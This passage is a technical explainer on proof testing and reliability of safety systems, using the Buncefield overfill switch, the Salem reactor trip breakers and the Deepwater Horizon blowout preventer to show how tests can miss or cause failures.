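| Dropped | Alarm sounds at once | No alarm, and the deck cannot set it off |

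Forgetting the padlock would have set off a nuisance alarm with the older contacts as soon as the lever fell, but with the new ones it became a dangerous undetected failure. The older contacts are not a complete safeguard, however. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, originally covered only double-throw switches, but HSE later extended it to some single-throw ones, depending on where the magnet sits.

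HOSL's own safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment with something different, but nobody carried one out. Comparing the two switches would have been enough to prompt a review, since the old one had a large displacer and a cord and the new one had a small weight and a lever.

### Monthly tests and their gaps

The written test regime was better than the one at Texas City. Each month, technicians were supposed to check that every tank's high-level switch set off the alarm. Once a year, they were supposed to trigger a real shutdown from one tank, which did not prove that the other tanks' switches could close the valves. Investigators found no record of how the site had chosen either interval.

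In practice, staff did not always finish the monthly tests on time, record the results properly or cover every tank in service. They timed the tests to coincide with the month-end dipping of the tanks, when they measured the contents by hand, and the dipping seems to have taken priority. Nobody revised the procedure when the new switches arrived, so it never mentioned the padlock. There is no record of a test straight after installation. The first satisfactory result for the new switches came from the test due at the end of July 2004, which staff completed in August.

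These tests could not have revealed the fault. A technician began by raising the lever, which lifted the magnet carrier to the reed switch whether the lever had been level or hanging down for the previous month, so the alarm sounded and the switch passed. HSE warned that an unlocked switch may appear to work when tested but be inoperative in normal service. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that operating staff at Buncefield said the switch was not working, although the maintenance tests indicated that it was.

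The technician could have caught the fault only by looking at the lever before touching it. Engineers call this recording the "as found" condition. A lever hanging down at the start of a test means the tank has been unprotected for up to a month, even if the test then goes perfectly. It also means something is wrong with the way people finish the tests.

### Protection that staff knew was missing

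The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 had failed, but kept using the tank for three months until the switch was replaced. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. There is no evidence that anyone arranged another way to prevent an overflow.

The formula λDU·T/2 covers only failures that stay hidden between tests. It leaves out known outages like these, which can easily add more to the probability of failure than the hidden failures do. Nine months without protection is 7.5 per cent of ten years, so it adds 0.075 to the average probability over that period that the switch will not work when needed. This is about 17 times the example device's PFDavg of 0.0044 with yearly tests, and is enough by itself to put the function in the SIL 1 band.

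The level gauge was also unreliable, sticking 14 times between 31 August 2005, when Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance, and the night of the explosion. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle. At other times they called in Motherwell, whose engineers freed it but never found out why it stuck. Nobody recorded any of the 14 episodes in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor was worried enough to ask for a second high-level switch.

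This kind of fault is easy to detect automatically, because a level reading that stays constant while petrol flows into the tank must be wrong. Later versions of the gauging system could compare the reading with the flow and raise an alarm. Without that comparison, detecting each episode depended on a supervisor noticing that the reading had stopped changing.

Fourteen episodes in 102 days is about 50 a year. Even if supervisors noticed 49 out of every 50 in time, the independent switch would face a demand about once a year, which is the limit of what the IEC counts as rare. A risk assessment for overfilling Tank 912 had counted the gauge as a SIL 1 protective system. The gauge was too unreliable for that rating, and it should not have been counted as protection at all, because it was part of the ordinary control of filling and its failure was the event the site needed protection against.

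### When the test disables the device

Frequent testing gives a low calculated PFDavg. If the owner tests the example device monthly (every 730 hours), λDU·T/2 is about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band.

But a test that leaves the device disabled, like a forgotten override, costs it the whole of the following interval. If each test has a probability p of doing this, and the next test either restores the device or repeats the mistake, the average over many intervals is:

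PFDavg = p + (1 − p)·λDU·T/2

However often people test, PFDavg cannot fall below p.

| Test interval | p = 0 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.0054 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Five years | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.12 |

An error probability of 0.01 is not pessimistic for manual work. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) uses that figure as an illustrative probability of a mistake in a weekly task. At that error probability, the example device performs worse with monthly tests than it would with yearly tests that technicians always finished correctly.

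To stay in SIL 3 with monthly tests, the device needs a p below about 0.0006, or fewer than one mistake in 1,600 tests. For a single device, that is one mistake in about 130 years, so no site could confirm the figure from that device's records. A SIL 3 claim that relies on frequent manual testing therefore depends partly on how reliably people carry out the tests, which the usual calculation leaves out.

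At Buncefield, p may have been close to 1, because a technician who conscientiously followed the usual practice could produce the failure every month. HOSL's staff did not know that the padlock mattered, and it seems that nobody at Motherwell did either. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the lever was left after the periodic tests either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. With one demand a year and faultless monthly tests, the example device would let a tank overflow about once in 2,700 years. With a p of 0.01, it would do so about once a century, and if every test disabled the switch, it would do so at every demand.

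The equation assumes that a mistake lasts for only one test interval, but some damage lasts longer. If a technician bends a part that the test does not exercise, later tests will pass even though the device will not work until somebody overhauls it. If each test has a 0.01 probability of causing such damage, there is an 11 per cent chance that the device has it after 12 tests. More frequent testing then increases the risk, because each test is another chance to cause damage.

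At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, two closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for the first eight minutes of the accident, and a maintenance tag hid one of the indicator lights that would have shown they were closed. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and may have failed to reopen them, but the presidential commission could not establish why they were closed during the accident.

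### How often to test

Even a test that ends correctly has a cost if the device cannot act during it. Call the time out of service τ. With one test in every interval T, the device is unavailable for testing during a fraction τ/T of the time, so

PFDavg ≈ λDU·T/2 + τ/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives λDU/2 = τ/T², and the best interval is

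T = √(2τ/λDU)

At that interval the two terms are equal, and PFDavg has its lowest possible value, √(2λDU·τ).

If each test takes the example device out of service for two hours, the best test interval is √(4 / 0.000001) = 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, which gives a PFDavg of 0.002. Monthly tests would raise it to 0.0031 and yearly tests to 0.0046. Missing the optimum raises PFDavg only modestly, so a plant need not follow the formula to the week.

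Under the same formula, no test interval brings the example device into SIL 3 if each test takes two hours. Each test would have to take less than half an hour.

Including the error probability p hardly changes the best test interval, because p adds nearly the same amount at any interval. A site that finds mistakes after its tests should work on reducing them and keep roughly the same schedule, unless the mistakes are lasting ones.

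Time out of service matters only if a demand can arrive during it. A storage tank that nobody is filling cannot overflow, so testing its switch between deliveries makes τ effectively zero. HSE advises against overriding overfill protection while a tank is filling. A reactor or a continuous chemical process may have no such quiet period, so the optimum is a real constraint there.

### Restoring the device and checking it

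HSE recommends a proof test both before and after any maintenance or calibration. The first test shows whether the device would have worked, and the second shows whether the work has introduced a fault. Testing twice would catch a miswired sensor, but it would not have caught the fault at Buncefield, because the second test of the TAV switch would also have ended with a technician letting go of the lever. The procedure has to end with someone inspecting how the device has been left.

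HSE specified how to secure the TAV switch's lever after a test. The technician returns the lever to a right angle with the switch body, so that the holes line up, and secures it with a padlock or another fixing that needs a key or tool to remove. The lever should then have only minimal free play. A second person can check the lever's position, fixing and free play by eye.

If an independent checker misses one error in ten, p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the example device's PFDavg with monthly tests falls from 0.010 to 0.0014. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the checker knows what the correct state looks like. Two people who both believed the padlock was there to deter thieves would have approved the same mistake.

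Changing the equipment is more dependable. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, which prevents this particular error whether or not technicians understand it. The lower position had never been useful on Tank 912, where the switch only had to detect a high level.

Some overrides are necessary, and for these HSE calls for a time limit, an authorised signature, a handover between shifts and a signal, such as an alarm, that the override is on. Like a self-check, the alarm alerts the control room to a failure that would otherwise be hidden.

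### Prosecutions and current guidance

Criminal proceedings against five companies ended at St Albans Crown Court on 16 July 2010. Total UK and British Pipeline Agency, which ran a neighbouring part of the depot, pleaded guilty. The court convicted HOSL of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, and HOSL also admitted causing pollution. The court convicted Motherwell and TAV of failing to protect people they did not employ and fined them £1,000 each. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts total fines and costs at £9.5 million, but the sums that the COMAH Competent Authority itemised in 2011 add up to about £8.4 million.

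Regulators, industry and trade unions jointly wrote the 2009 standards, which are still the British benchmark for petrol tanks. The standards apply to large tanks that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. They call for overfill protection of at least SIL 1 that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge and preferably automatic. SIL 1 is a modest requirement, and the owner has to show in a risk assessment whether a particular tank needs more.

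The standards call for an end-to-end proof test where practicable, from the detector at the liquid's surface to the valve or pump that stops the flow, with real liquid operating the sensor. HSE accepts a simulated test only if the owner can show that nothing could prevent the liquid from operating the sensor at a genuine high level. The TAV switch without its padlock would not meet that condition. The standards also recommend continuous-reading sensors over simple switches. A continuous reading can be compared with the gauge's at all times, and a disagreement can raise an alarm without waiting for a test.

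In the United States, the corresponding document is the American Petroleum Institute's *Overfill Prevention for Storage Tanks in Petroleum Facilities* (2020), which the institute reconfirmed in November 2025. In Britain, HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* covers overfilling of the equipment that captures petrol vapour at fuel terminals. It tells owners to find out which of the equipment's safety functions depend on the ordinary control system, and to physically check that every safety function they have identified is in place.

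## The Salem reactor trip breakers, 1983

On the evening of 22 February 1983, both circuit breakers that shut down the Unit 1 reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal. An operator shut the reactor down manually 3.6 seconds later, and the staff mistook the event for a successful automatic shutdown. The manual shutdown hid the failure during a real demand, much as a technician at Buncefield hid a fault during tests by lifting the part of the switch that had dropped. The Salem staff restarted the reactor, and both breakers failed again on 25 February.

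### Two breakers, each with two ways to open

Salem Unit 1, owned in 1983 by Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), is a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse. Electric power holds the reactor's control rods out of the core. If the power stops, the rods drop in and end the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or scram.

The power passes through two trip breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods. The safety function fails only if both stay closed, so reliability engineers treat the breakers as a redundant pair despite the series wiring.

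Each breaker has two mechanisms that can open it. The undervoltage attachment contains a coil that is always powered. When the protection system cuts that power, a latch releases a lever, which lifts the breaker's trip bar. The shunt coil instead opens the breaker when it receives power. Houston (1983), an assistant director at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared the two in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*.

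| | Undervoltage attachment | Shunt coil |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the breaker when | its 48-volt supply stops | it receives 125 volts |
| If its own supply fails | the breaker opens | the coil cannot act |
| Signals that operated it in 1983 | automatic and manual | manual only |
| Test interval before the failures | two months | one week |

Of the two trip devices, the undervoltage attachment is the fail-safe one, because a power cut shuts the reactor down. It was also less reliable, with a coil that is always warm and a more complicated latch. Houston attributed over 70 per cent of known trip breaker failures to it. The automatic signal at Salem acted only through this attachment.

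### Two failures in three days

On 22 February, operators were switching the reactor's electrical supplies during a routine startup at 20 per cent power. One supply failed, which stopped a coolant pump and cut power to the controls and instruments of the only feedwater pump in use. The water level in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, fell quickly. At 9:56 p.m. the low level triggered an automatic trip signal. A supervisor ordered a manual trip at about the same time, but the operator accidentally pulled the switch handle off the panel and had to put it back first. The manual signal operated both mechanisms, and the shunt coils opened the breakers.

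The plant computer had printed the times of both signals. A working breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the 3.6-second delay was enough to reveal the failure. In a June letter to Senator Joseph Biden, the NRC (1983) explained that the staff who reviewed the trip used the printout to check the order of events but not the intervals between them. No procedure required them to check the timing. They concentrated on the electrical fault, and a manager approved the restart the next afternoon.

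At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, the water level in one steam generator fell too low. Both breakers stayed closed until operators, responding to the state of the plant, tripped the reactor manually about 25 seconds later. They had seen the trip alarm but did not trust it, and tests later confirmed that a signal too brief to open the breakers could set off the alarm. The operators took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed.

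The same day, the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) warned other plants. It also described the trip of 22 February, but concluded that nobody could establish whether the automatic or the manual signal had opened the breakers. A day later, after questions from NRC inspectors, PSE&G rechecked the printout, and the recorded times showed which signal had opened them.

Neither event damaged the reactor. According to the NRC, a manual trip within 30 seconds would have prevented appreciable overheating even at full power with all feedwater lost. After about a minute and a half without a trip, the pressure could have risen high enough to deform valves needed for emergency cooling.

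A later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimated the conditional probability of core damage, given the breaker failures, at 0.0023 for each event and 0.0046 for the two together. It assumed a 10 per cent chance that operators would not trip the reactor manually, and about a 2.3 per cent chance of core damage if they did not. The estimates are probably high, because the analysis used a general model that may have required more cooling and pressure relief than a reactor needs at 12 or 20 per cent power.

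The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty, partly for PSE&G's failure to investigate earlier breaker faults. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #106*, describes it as the agency's largest fine until then.

### A latch that stuck some of the time

In *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff found that the main cause of the breaker failures was excessive wear in the undervoltage attachments, accelerated by lack of lubrication and improper maintenance. Dust and frequent operation probably contributed.

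PSE&G installed the breakers in 1976 and did no preventive maintenance on them until January 1983, although the manuals recommended it. Westinghouse had also written to plants in 1974, after an attachment stuck during a test at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. It advised inspecting and cleaning the breakers every six months at first, and occasionally applying a little dry lubricant to the latch. PSE&G said it did not know of the letter.

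Salem had two more recent warnings, both from Unit 2. On 20 August 1982, one breaker failed to open in a test, and staff replaced a coil. On 6 January 1983, one breaker stuck during a real trip, but the other opened and shut the reactor down. Staff blamed dirt and corrosion, then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, who had not heard of the 1974 letter either. They used a spray that Westinghouse had not recommended. The quality assurance department did not review the job because the work order classed it as unrelated to safety. Lochbaum suggests that the spray may have turned sticky. The NRC staff thought the preceding years of wear mattered more.

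All the Unit 1 breakers passed their tests after this work, and both opened correctly in real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. The breaker that stuck on 6 January opened 25 minutes later. PSE&G's *Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983) reports that one of the removed attachments unlatched every time in the company's laboratory, despite visible wear, burrs and dirt. This is weak evidence that the attachment was sound, because the NRC's consultants believed someone had lubricated the failed devices before anyone examined them.

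The formula λDU·T/2 assumes that a device works until it fails and then stays failed until the next test, but a worn latch can stick intermittently. If it sticks one time in five, a single test will miss the fault 80 per cent of the time, and ten tests in a row will all miss it 11 per cent of the time. Operating a stiff latch may also free it for the next attempt, so the first operation after weeks at rest is the most informative.

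Before the restart, Westinghouse operated each new attachment 25 times, and PSE&G operated it ten more times after installation, at half-hour intervals. None failed. With 95 per cent confidence, 35 successes rule out a probability of sticking above about 8 per cent, which is a low standard for a device needed to shut down a reactor. The NRC staff also wanted a bench test of 2,000 cycles, which would lower that limit to 0.15 per cent if no failure occurred.

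The tests may have worn the latches. An interim draft of the NRC's restart report estimated that attachments of this type might operate 20 or 30 times in their life in ordinary industrial use. At Salem they operated about 50 times a year. The weekly shunt tests did not operate the undervoltage latch, but they jarred it each time the breaker opened, and the investigators suspected that this had nicked its surfaces.

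### The arithmetic for a redundant pair

If either of two identical devices can do the job, the safety function fails only when both are dead. Suppose technicians test both at the same time, at intervals of T. At a time t after the test, each device has failed with a probability of about λDU·t. If the failures are independent, the probability that both have failed is λDU²t². The average over the interval is

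PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λDU²t² dt = λDU²T²/3

Squaring the single-device average, λDU·T/2, would give λDU²T²/4, which is too low because it doesn't account for both devices' failure probabilities peaking at the same time, just before the test.

Testing the devices alternately avoids that coincidence. Each device still has a test every T, but the second device's test falls halfway between two tests of the first. When t has passed since the latest test, that device has failed with probability λDU·t and the other with probability λDU·(t + T/2). The pattern repeats every T/2, with the devices changing places, so it is enough to average over that period:

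PFDavg = (2/T) ∫₀^(T/2) λDU²·t·(t + T/2) dt = 5λDU²T²/24

Alternating the tests on a pair of devices reduces their PFDavg to five-eighths of the figure for simultaneous tests, with the same number of tests. With yearly tests, a pair of example devices has a PFDavg of 0.000026 if technicians test them together and 0.000016 if they alternate. A single example device has a PFDavg of 0.0044.

Common-cause failure adds much more to PFDavg than either figure because one event disables both devices. If only 5 per cent of the example device's failures also disable its partner, they add about 0.0002 with simultaneous tests, more than eight times the figure for independent failures. Alternating the tests reduces this contribution too, provided that the crew immediately tests the other device whenever one fails its test. A shared failure then stays hidden for a quarter of T on average instead of half.

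Technicians at Salem alternated the tests, checking one breaker's undervoltage attachment one month and the other's the next. With the failure rate that Houston used, 0.095 a year, and 62 days between tests of the same breaker, the formula gives a PFDavg of 0.000054, so both breakers should fail together on about one demand in 18,000. They failed together on two demands in three days because they had the same design, age and neglected maintenance.

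### How often should Salem test its breakers?

Houston sent his calculation to a colleague on 4 March 1983, a week after the second failure. PSE&G had proposed testing each undervoltage attachment every 31 days and each shunt coil every seven. To check whether these intervals were reasonable, Houston worked backwards from a target unavailability of 0.00003 for the trip system. His two models made opposite assumptions about common causes, and their results match the formulas λT/2 and λ²T²/3.

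| Assumption | Failure rate | Longest test interval |
|---|---|---|
| The pair fails as a single unit | once in 250 years | about 6 days |
| The breakers fail independently | 0.095 a year | about 35 days |
| The breakers fail independently, with Westinghouse's failure data | about 0.004 a year, as implied by the interval | 2.5 years |

The first rate came from one system failure in 250 years of operation at Westinghouse reactors, counting the two Salem events as one. Counting them separately would have halved the interval to less than three days. The second rate came from 21 breaker failures in 220 reactor-years. But each reactor has two main trip breakers, so the rate per breaker should be nearer 0.048 a year, which would make the interval about 72 days. Houston also noted that his count of failures was probably slightly low, and a higher count would shorten the interval.

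The last row shows how much the source of the failure rate matters. Westinghouse's data implied a rate about 25 times lower than the regulator's records did. Hauge and colleagues describe a smaller, tenfold gap between manufacturers' predictions and experience in plants.

Houston wrote that both models might be "grossly oversimplified" and called for a detailed analysis by reliability specialists. He thought the results broadly supported PSE&G's intervals. That support is weak, because the results range from days to years and neither model describes a pair of breakers that sometimes fail together and sometimes separately.

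His engineering argument is stronger than his arithmetic. He advised against testing the shunt coils weekly because a technician might fail to restore the system afterwards. Testing also reduced redundancy, because a bypass breaker replaced the breaker under test and both breakers in service then received their signals from the same half of the protection logic. A single logic failure during the test could have prevented an automatic trip. He recommended testing the coils every 30 days, and PSE&G adopted a monthly schedule.

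### When a real demand counts as a test

A real demand can be an excellent proof test. It tests the equipment in the condition it would be in during an emergency, without a technician having touched it first. It also exercises the whole chain from the sensor to the final element, and adds no wear beyond what the plant needed anyway. The automatic signal on 22 February was a better test of Salem's breakers than the bimonthly test, and it exposed the fault, but the plant didn't benefit because nobody checked which signal had opened the breakers.

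Engineers call this masking, because a working part hides the failure of another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a breaker's undervoltage attachment has stuck and a 1 per cent chance that its shunt coil has failed. An operator trips the reactor manually, which uses both mechanisms, and the breaker opens. The chance that the attachment has stuck falls only to 9.9 per cent, because the shunt coil would almost certainly have opened the breaker by itself. If the breaker had opened when only the attachment received a signal, the owner would have known that the attachment worked. Masking can also occur between redundant control units, as on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

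If an owner treats a masked demand as a proof test and skips the next real test, the test interval doubles. A demand therefore counts as a test only of the parts that staff can show responded to it. At Salem, that meant comparing the time of the automatic signal with the time each breaker opened. It also meant checking the breakers separately, because either one can trip the reactor alone. Staff did notice the stuck breaker on 6 January, even though the shutdown had succeeded. Parts that the demand did not use still need their own test. For example, a trip on low water level does not test the pressure sensors that can also trip the reactor.

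PSE&G's new review procedure requires two qualified supervisors to examine the computer's record of events after every trip. They have to attach it to their report and note whether the first alarm agrees with it. If they cannot explain the trip, or doubt whether all the equipment worked properly, a review committee has to consider the case before the reactor restarts.

### Separate tests for each mechanism

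In July 1983 the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* extended the lessons to other plants. (An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip.) The most important hardware change was to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. The shunt coils worked on both occasions in February, so with this connection they would probably have opened Salem's breakers without an operator.

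The change also makes masking more common. Previously, an automatic trip used only the undervoltage attachments, so a breaker that opened before anyone touched the manual switch had a working attachment. Now every automatic trip operates both mechanisms, and an open breaker shows only that at least one of them worked. An undervoltage attachment could stay stuck through years of successful trips. The NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency also required plants to test the different trip mechanisms independently.

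Staff at Salem had to run three tests before each startup, unless they had done them in the previous 24 hours. The first cut power to the undervoltage coil through the protection system, the second energised the shunt coil from the control room, and the third checked the manual trip switches. Technicians repeated the first two every month.

Every six months they also measure how much force the undervoltage lever exerts and how much the trip bar needs. The lever must exert at least twice what the bar needs. These measurements can reveal a stiffening mechanism before it fails, which a pass-or-fail test cannot. When PSE&G first took them, all four breakers opened in time, but some trip bars needed up to 44 ounces, above Westinghouse's limit of 31. The cause was a set of brackets for a device that these breakers did not use. Removing the brackets brought all four within the limit.

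Having two different mechanisms to open a breaker protects against a sticking latch, but not against a fault in the breaker itself or a maintenance department's neglect of all the equipment. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed with his colleagues' view that the underlying causes at Salem had been found and resolved. The NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) record J. Ebersole's suggestion that the staff look for common-mode failures in all reactor safety systems instead of concentrating on the trip system.

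The breakers' later record was good. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reports that plants had installed the automatic shunt trips and set up the maintenance and testing programmes. In failure reports from 1986 to early 1991, the staff found several cases in which one mechanism had failed and only one in which both had failed to open a breaker. Another breaker failed to open fully during a routine test after the review. The NRC did not say how many operations the reports covered, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The agency still found the record good enough to drop its demand that plants test breakers to the end of their life and replace them on a fixed schedule.

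## The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico surged up to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The well's blowout preventer, on the seabed, had an automatic emergency system that should have cut the pipe running through the preventer and sealed the well, but the well stayed open and a major oil spill followed. Investigators later found wiring faults in both of the system's redundant control units. In any test of the whole system, one working control unit could have hidden the failure of the other, much as a manual trip hid the failure of the automatic trip at Salem.

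### The deadman function

BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Cameron made the blowout preventer. Most of the preventer's parts close around the drill pipe, but the blind shear ram has blades that cut through the pipe and then seal the well.

The crew normally operated all this from panels on the rig. The preventer also had a "deadman" function in case an explosion destroyed the connection. Once the crew had armed it, this function would close the shear ram without a command if three conditions held at once: the rig's power and communications had failed, the two control units had lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig had gone. It ran on batteries and bottles of pressurised fluid on the seabed.

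The control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, each held two electronic modules, A and B. Each module had its own 9-volt battery for its electronics, and the two modules in a pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the pod's valves. In each pod, one valve sent high-pressure fluid to the shear ram. This valve had two coils, one for each module, and either coil could open it. The system was designed so that any one of the four modules could seal the well.

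On the night of the accident, the crew closed a rubber seal around the pipe at about 9:43 p.m., but it leaked. At about 9:47 they closed a pipe ram, which held, but gas was already above it. The first explosion came two minutes later. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button, but it had no effect, probably because the explosion had cut the cables. That damage would also have met the deadman's three conditions. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that a working shear ram would probably not have prevented the first explosions or the deaths. It might have kept the rig from sinking and greatly reduced the spill.

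### Faults in both pods

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the fullest account of the faults. Its technical basis is the *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), which the contractor Engineering Services wrote for the board.

Each module should receive one signal showing that its own pod is alive and another showing that the other pod is. In module A of the blue pod, the wires for both signals were missing or went to the wrong place. Once the crew armed the deadman on 8 February 2010, the module behaved as if power and communications had already failed. It connected the 27-volt battery to two pressure sensors to detect a loss of hydraulic pressure. The battery would power those sensors for a few seconds in a real emergency, but here it powered them for weeks. Engineering Services calculated that this could have used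 up to 80 per cent of its useful capacity. The CSB believes that by 20 April the battery was too weak to open the valves. Both blue modules depended on it, so its failure disabled the whole pod.

In the yellow pod, one coil of the shear ram's valve was wired in reverse. Either coil alone could still open the valve, but their magnetic fields cancelled out when both had power, so the valve would have stayed shut if both modules had been working. The CSB thinks the valve opened on 20 April only because module B's 9-volt battery had also failed, which left coil A to act alone.

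| Module | Its own 9-volt battery | Shared 27-volt battery | Coils in the shear ram's valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue A | Sound | Drained | Correct |
| Blue B | Sound | Drained | Correct |
| Yellow A | Sound | Sound | Opposed to each other |
| Yellow B | Probably failed | Sound | Opposed to each other |

The usual arithmetic for redundancy has no place for the yellow pod's fault. It assumes that an extra working channel can only help.

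### Test units and batteries that misled the investigators

Salvage crews raised the yellow pod in May 2010 and the blue pod in July. Neither completed the deadman sequence correctly on deck. After crews raised the preventer in September, the certification company Det Norske Veritas examined it at a NASA site near New Orleans. The company's *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011) covers the first phase of that work. A court ordered a second phase, which ran from April to June 2011.

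In the first phase, the yellow pod's valve seemed to open on some attempts and not on others. The cause lay in the portable test units that sent the commands. One type had a switch marked for one coil or both, so the testers assumed that it could energise both, but it only ever energised one. The other type had no switch, so the testers assumed that it energised one coil, but it always energised both. Earlier investigation reports had therefore stated that the valve worked with both coils energised. In the second phase, technicians took the valve apart and found the reversed wires, then checked the test units. These findings explained all but one of the puzzling results.

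Lithium cells of this type hold nearly their full voltage until they are almost exhausted, and their voltage recovers somewhat after a rest, so it is hard to judge their remaining charge from voltage alone. The table gives the readings, in volts, that Engineering Services collected for the yellow pod's two 9-volt batteries, which came from the same production batch.

| Check | Module A | Module B |
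|---|---|---|
| No load, on deck, May 2010 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| No load, on arrival for forensic tests | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Light load (20 ohms) for two minutes | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Realistic load (1.5 ohms) for 75 seconds, warm | 6.84 | 2.33 |
| Realistic load (1.5 ohms) for 75 seconds, cold | 6.43 | 1.61 |

The module needs about 6 volts from its battery to restart its computer. The light load drew less than 0.4 amps, whereas a real deadman sequence draws 4 to 7 amps, according to Cameron's documents. Part of module B's decline may be real deterioration, because the realistic tests came last, in June 2011.

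On 3 March 2011, between the light and the realistic load tests, the investigators ran the deadman sequence three times with the original valve in the yellow pod. In the first run, the valve opened late and pressure reached the ram for seven seconds instead of about 30. The next two runs were normal. Engineering Services infers that module B's battery died during the first run and so stopped opposing coil A. It reproduced the effect on a similar valve by reversing one coil and then cutting one power supply.

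### Did the deadman work?

The CSB argues that module B was probably dead on 20 April, because a battery that failed in a warm building would have failed sooner in cold water. However, the yellow pod failed its deadman test on deck in May 2010, and if module B had been dead then, coil A should have opened the valve. On the CSB's account, the battery must therefore have failed on the seabed, recovered on deck and failed again ten months later.

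Engineering Services tried to show that this was possible. It estimated that the tests between the accident and the final failure used about 1 per cent of the battery's capacity. Warmth could have restored 1 to 2 per cent, and rest another 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The margin is small, and the estimates are based on a reading of the manufacturer's chart and a trial with smaller cells. If module B was working, the two modules might have fired at slightly different times. In bench tests, a delay of more than a quarter of a second let the valve open in short pulses, which might have moved the ram part of the way.

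According to the CSB, Transocean argued instead that the blue pod fired successfully on 20 April and that its 27-volt battery ran down afterwards. Transocean also dated the blue pod's batteries to April 2009 and cited an inspection that had found all the batteries new. Engineering Services replied that the rig's spare pod was in the blue position, with batteries last changed in November 2007. The date codes on the cells, from 2005 and 2006, support this. The rig's records identified pods variously by number, colour or position, so a battery's age could easily be recorded against the wrong pod. The missing wires favour the CSB's explanation of the drained battery, but nobody tested when or how they came to be missing.

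The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council doubted that the deadman had closed the ram. Nobody saw the flow of oil and gas drop after the explosion, as it should have if the ram had nearly closed off the pipe. They thought it more likely that the ram closed on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a separate emergency function. They reported before the results of the second phase became public, and described the faults in both pods as disputed. The CSB accepts that the vehicle triggered that function but says the ram could already have closed.

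Whichever day the ram closed, the pipe had already bent to one side. The blades did not span the full width of the opening, so they cut only part of the pipe. The rest jammed between the blocks that carry the blades and kept the ram from closing far enough to seal.

The investigators also disagreed about what bent the pipe. Det Norske Veritas blamed the upward force of the flowing well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council doubted this and thought the weight of some 61 tonnes of pipe above the preventer was a more likely cause. The CSB blamed the pressure inside the pipe, which rose far above the pressure outside when the crew closed the pipe ram. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the pressure pushes on a larger area of wall on the outside of a slight curve, so the curve grows until the pipe buckles. If the CSB is right, closing the pipe ram, the crew's one successful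 action that night, moved the pipe to where the shear ram could not cut it. The CSB considered the weight theory unlikely but could not rule it out.

No test of the electronics would have revealed this limit. Cutting pipe can damage the blades, so crews test shear rams with no pipe between them. Before 20 April, the ram might have failed to cut even a straight pipe, because the rig did all its drilling with thicker pipe that the ram could not reliably cut.

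### Why an integrated test passes

In an integrated test, the crew cuts the power and hydraulic supply to the whole preventer and checks whether the shear ram closes. The ram closes if any one of the four modules works. If the blue pod's battery had been charged, the Deepwater Horizon's system could have passed despite the faults in both pods.

Suppose each of the four modules independently has a 10 per cent chance of having failed. Before the test, the chance that all four work is 65.61 per cent. A pass rules out only the case in which all four have failed, so it raises that chance to 65.62 per cent. A pass is therefore good evidence that the ram will close today, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the redundancy is intact.

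The cost builds up over the years. Take a pair of devices, either of which can do the job, and test them only together. At age s, both are dead with a probability of about λDU²s². The latest test, at age a, showed that they were not both dead then, so the probability of an undiscovered double failure is λDU²(s² − a²). Averaged over N test intervals, this gives

PFDavg ≈ λDU²T²(3N − 1)/6

When N is 1, this reduces to λDU²T²/3, as in the Salem calculation. For two example devices tested yearly and replaced after 15 years, integrated testing gives 0.00056, about 22 times the 0.000026 that separate tests would give. Common-cause failures reduce this ratio, because both kinds of test find them. If 5 per cent of failures disable both devices, the ratio falls to about three.

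An integrated test is still useful because it exercises the parts that all the channels share and can show whether the channels interfere with one another.

### Testing each module, in both orders

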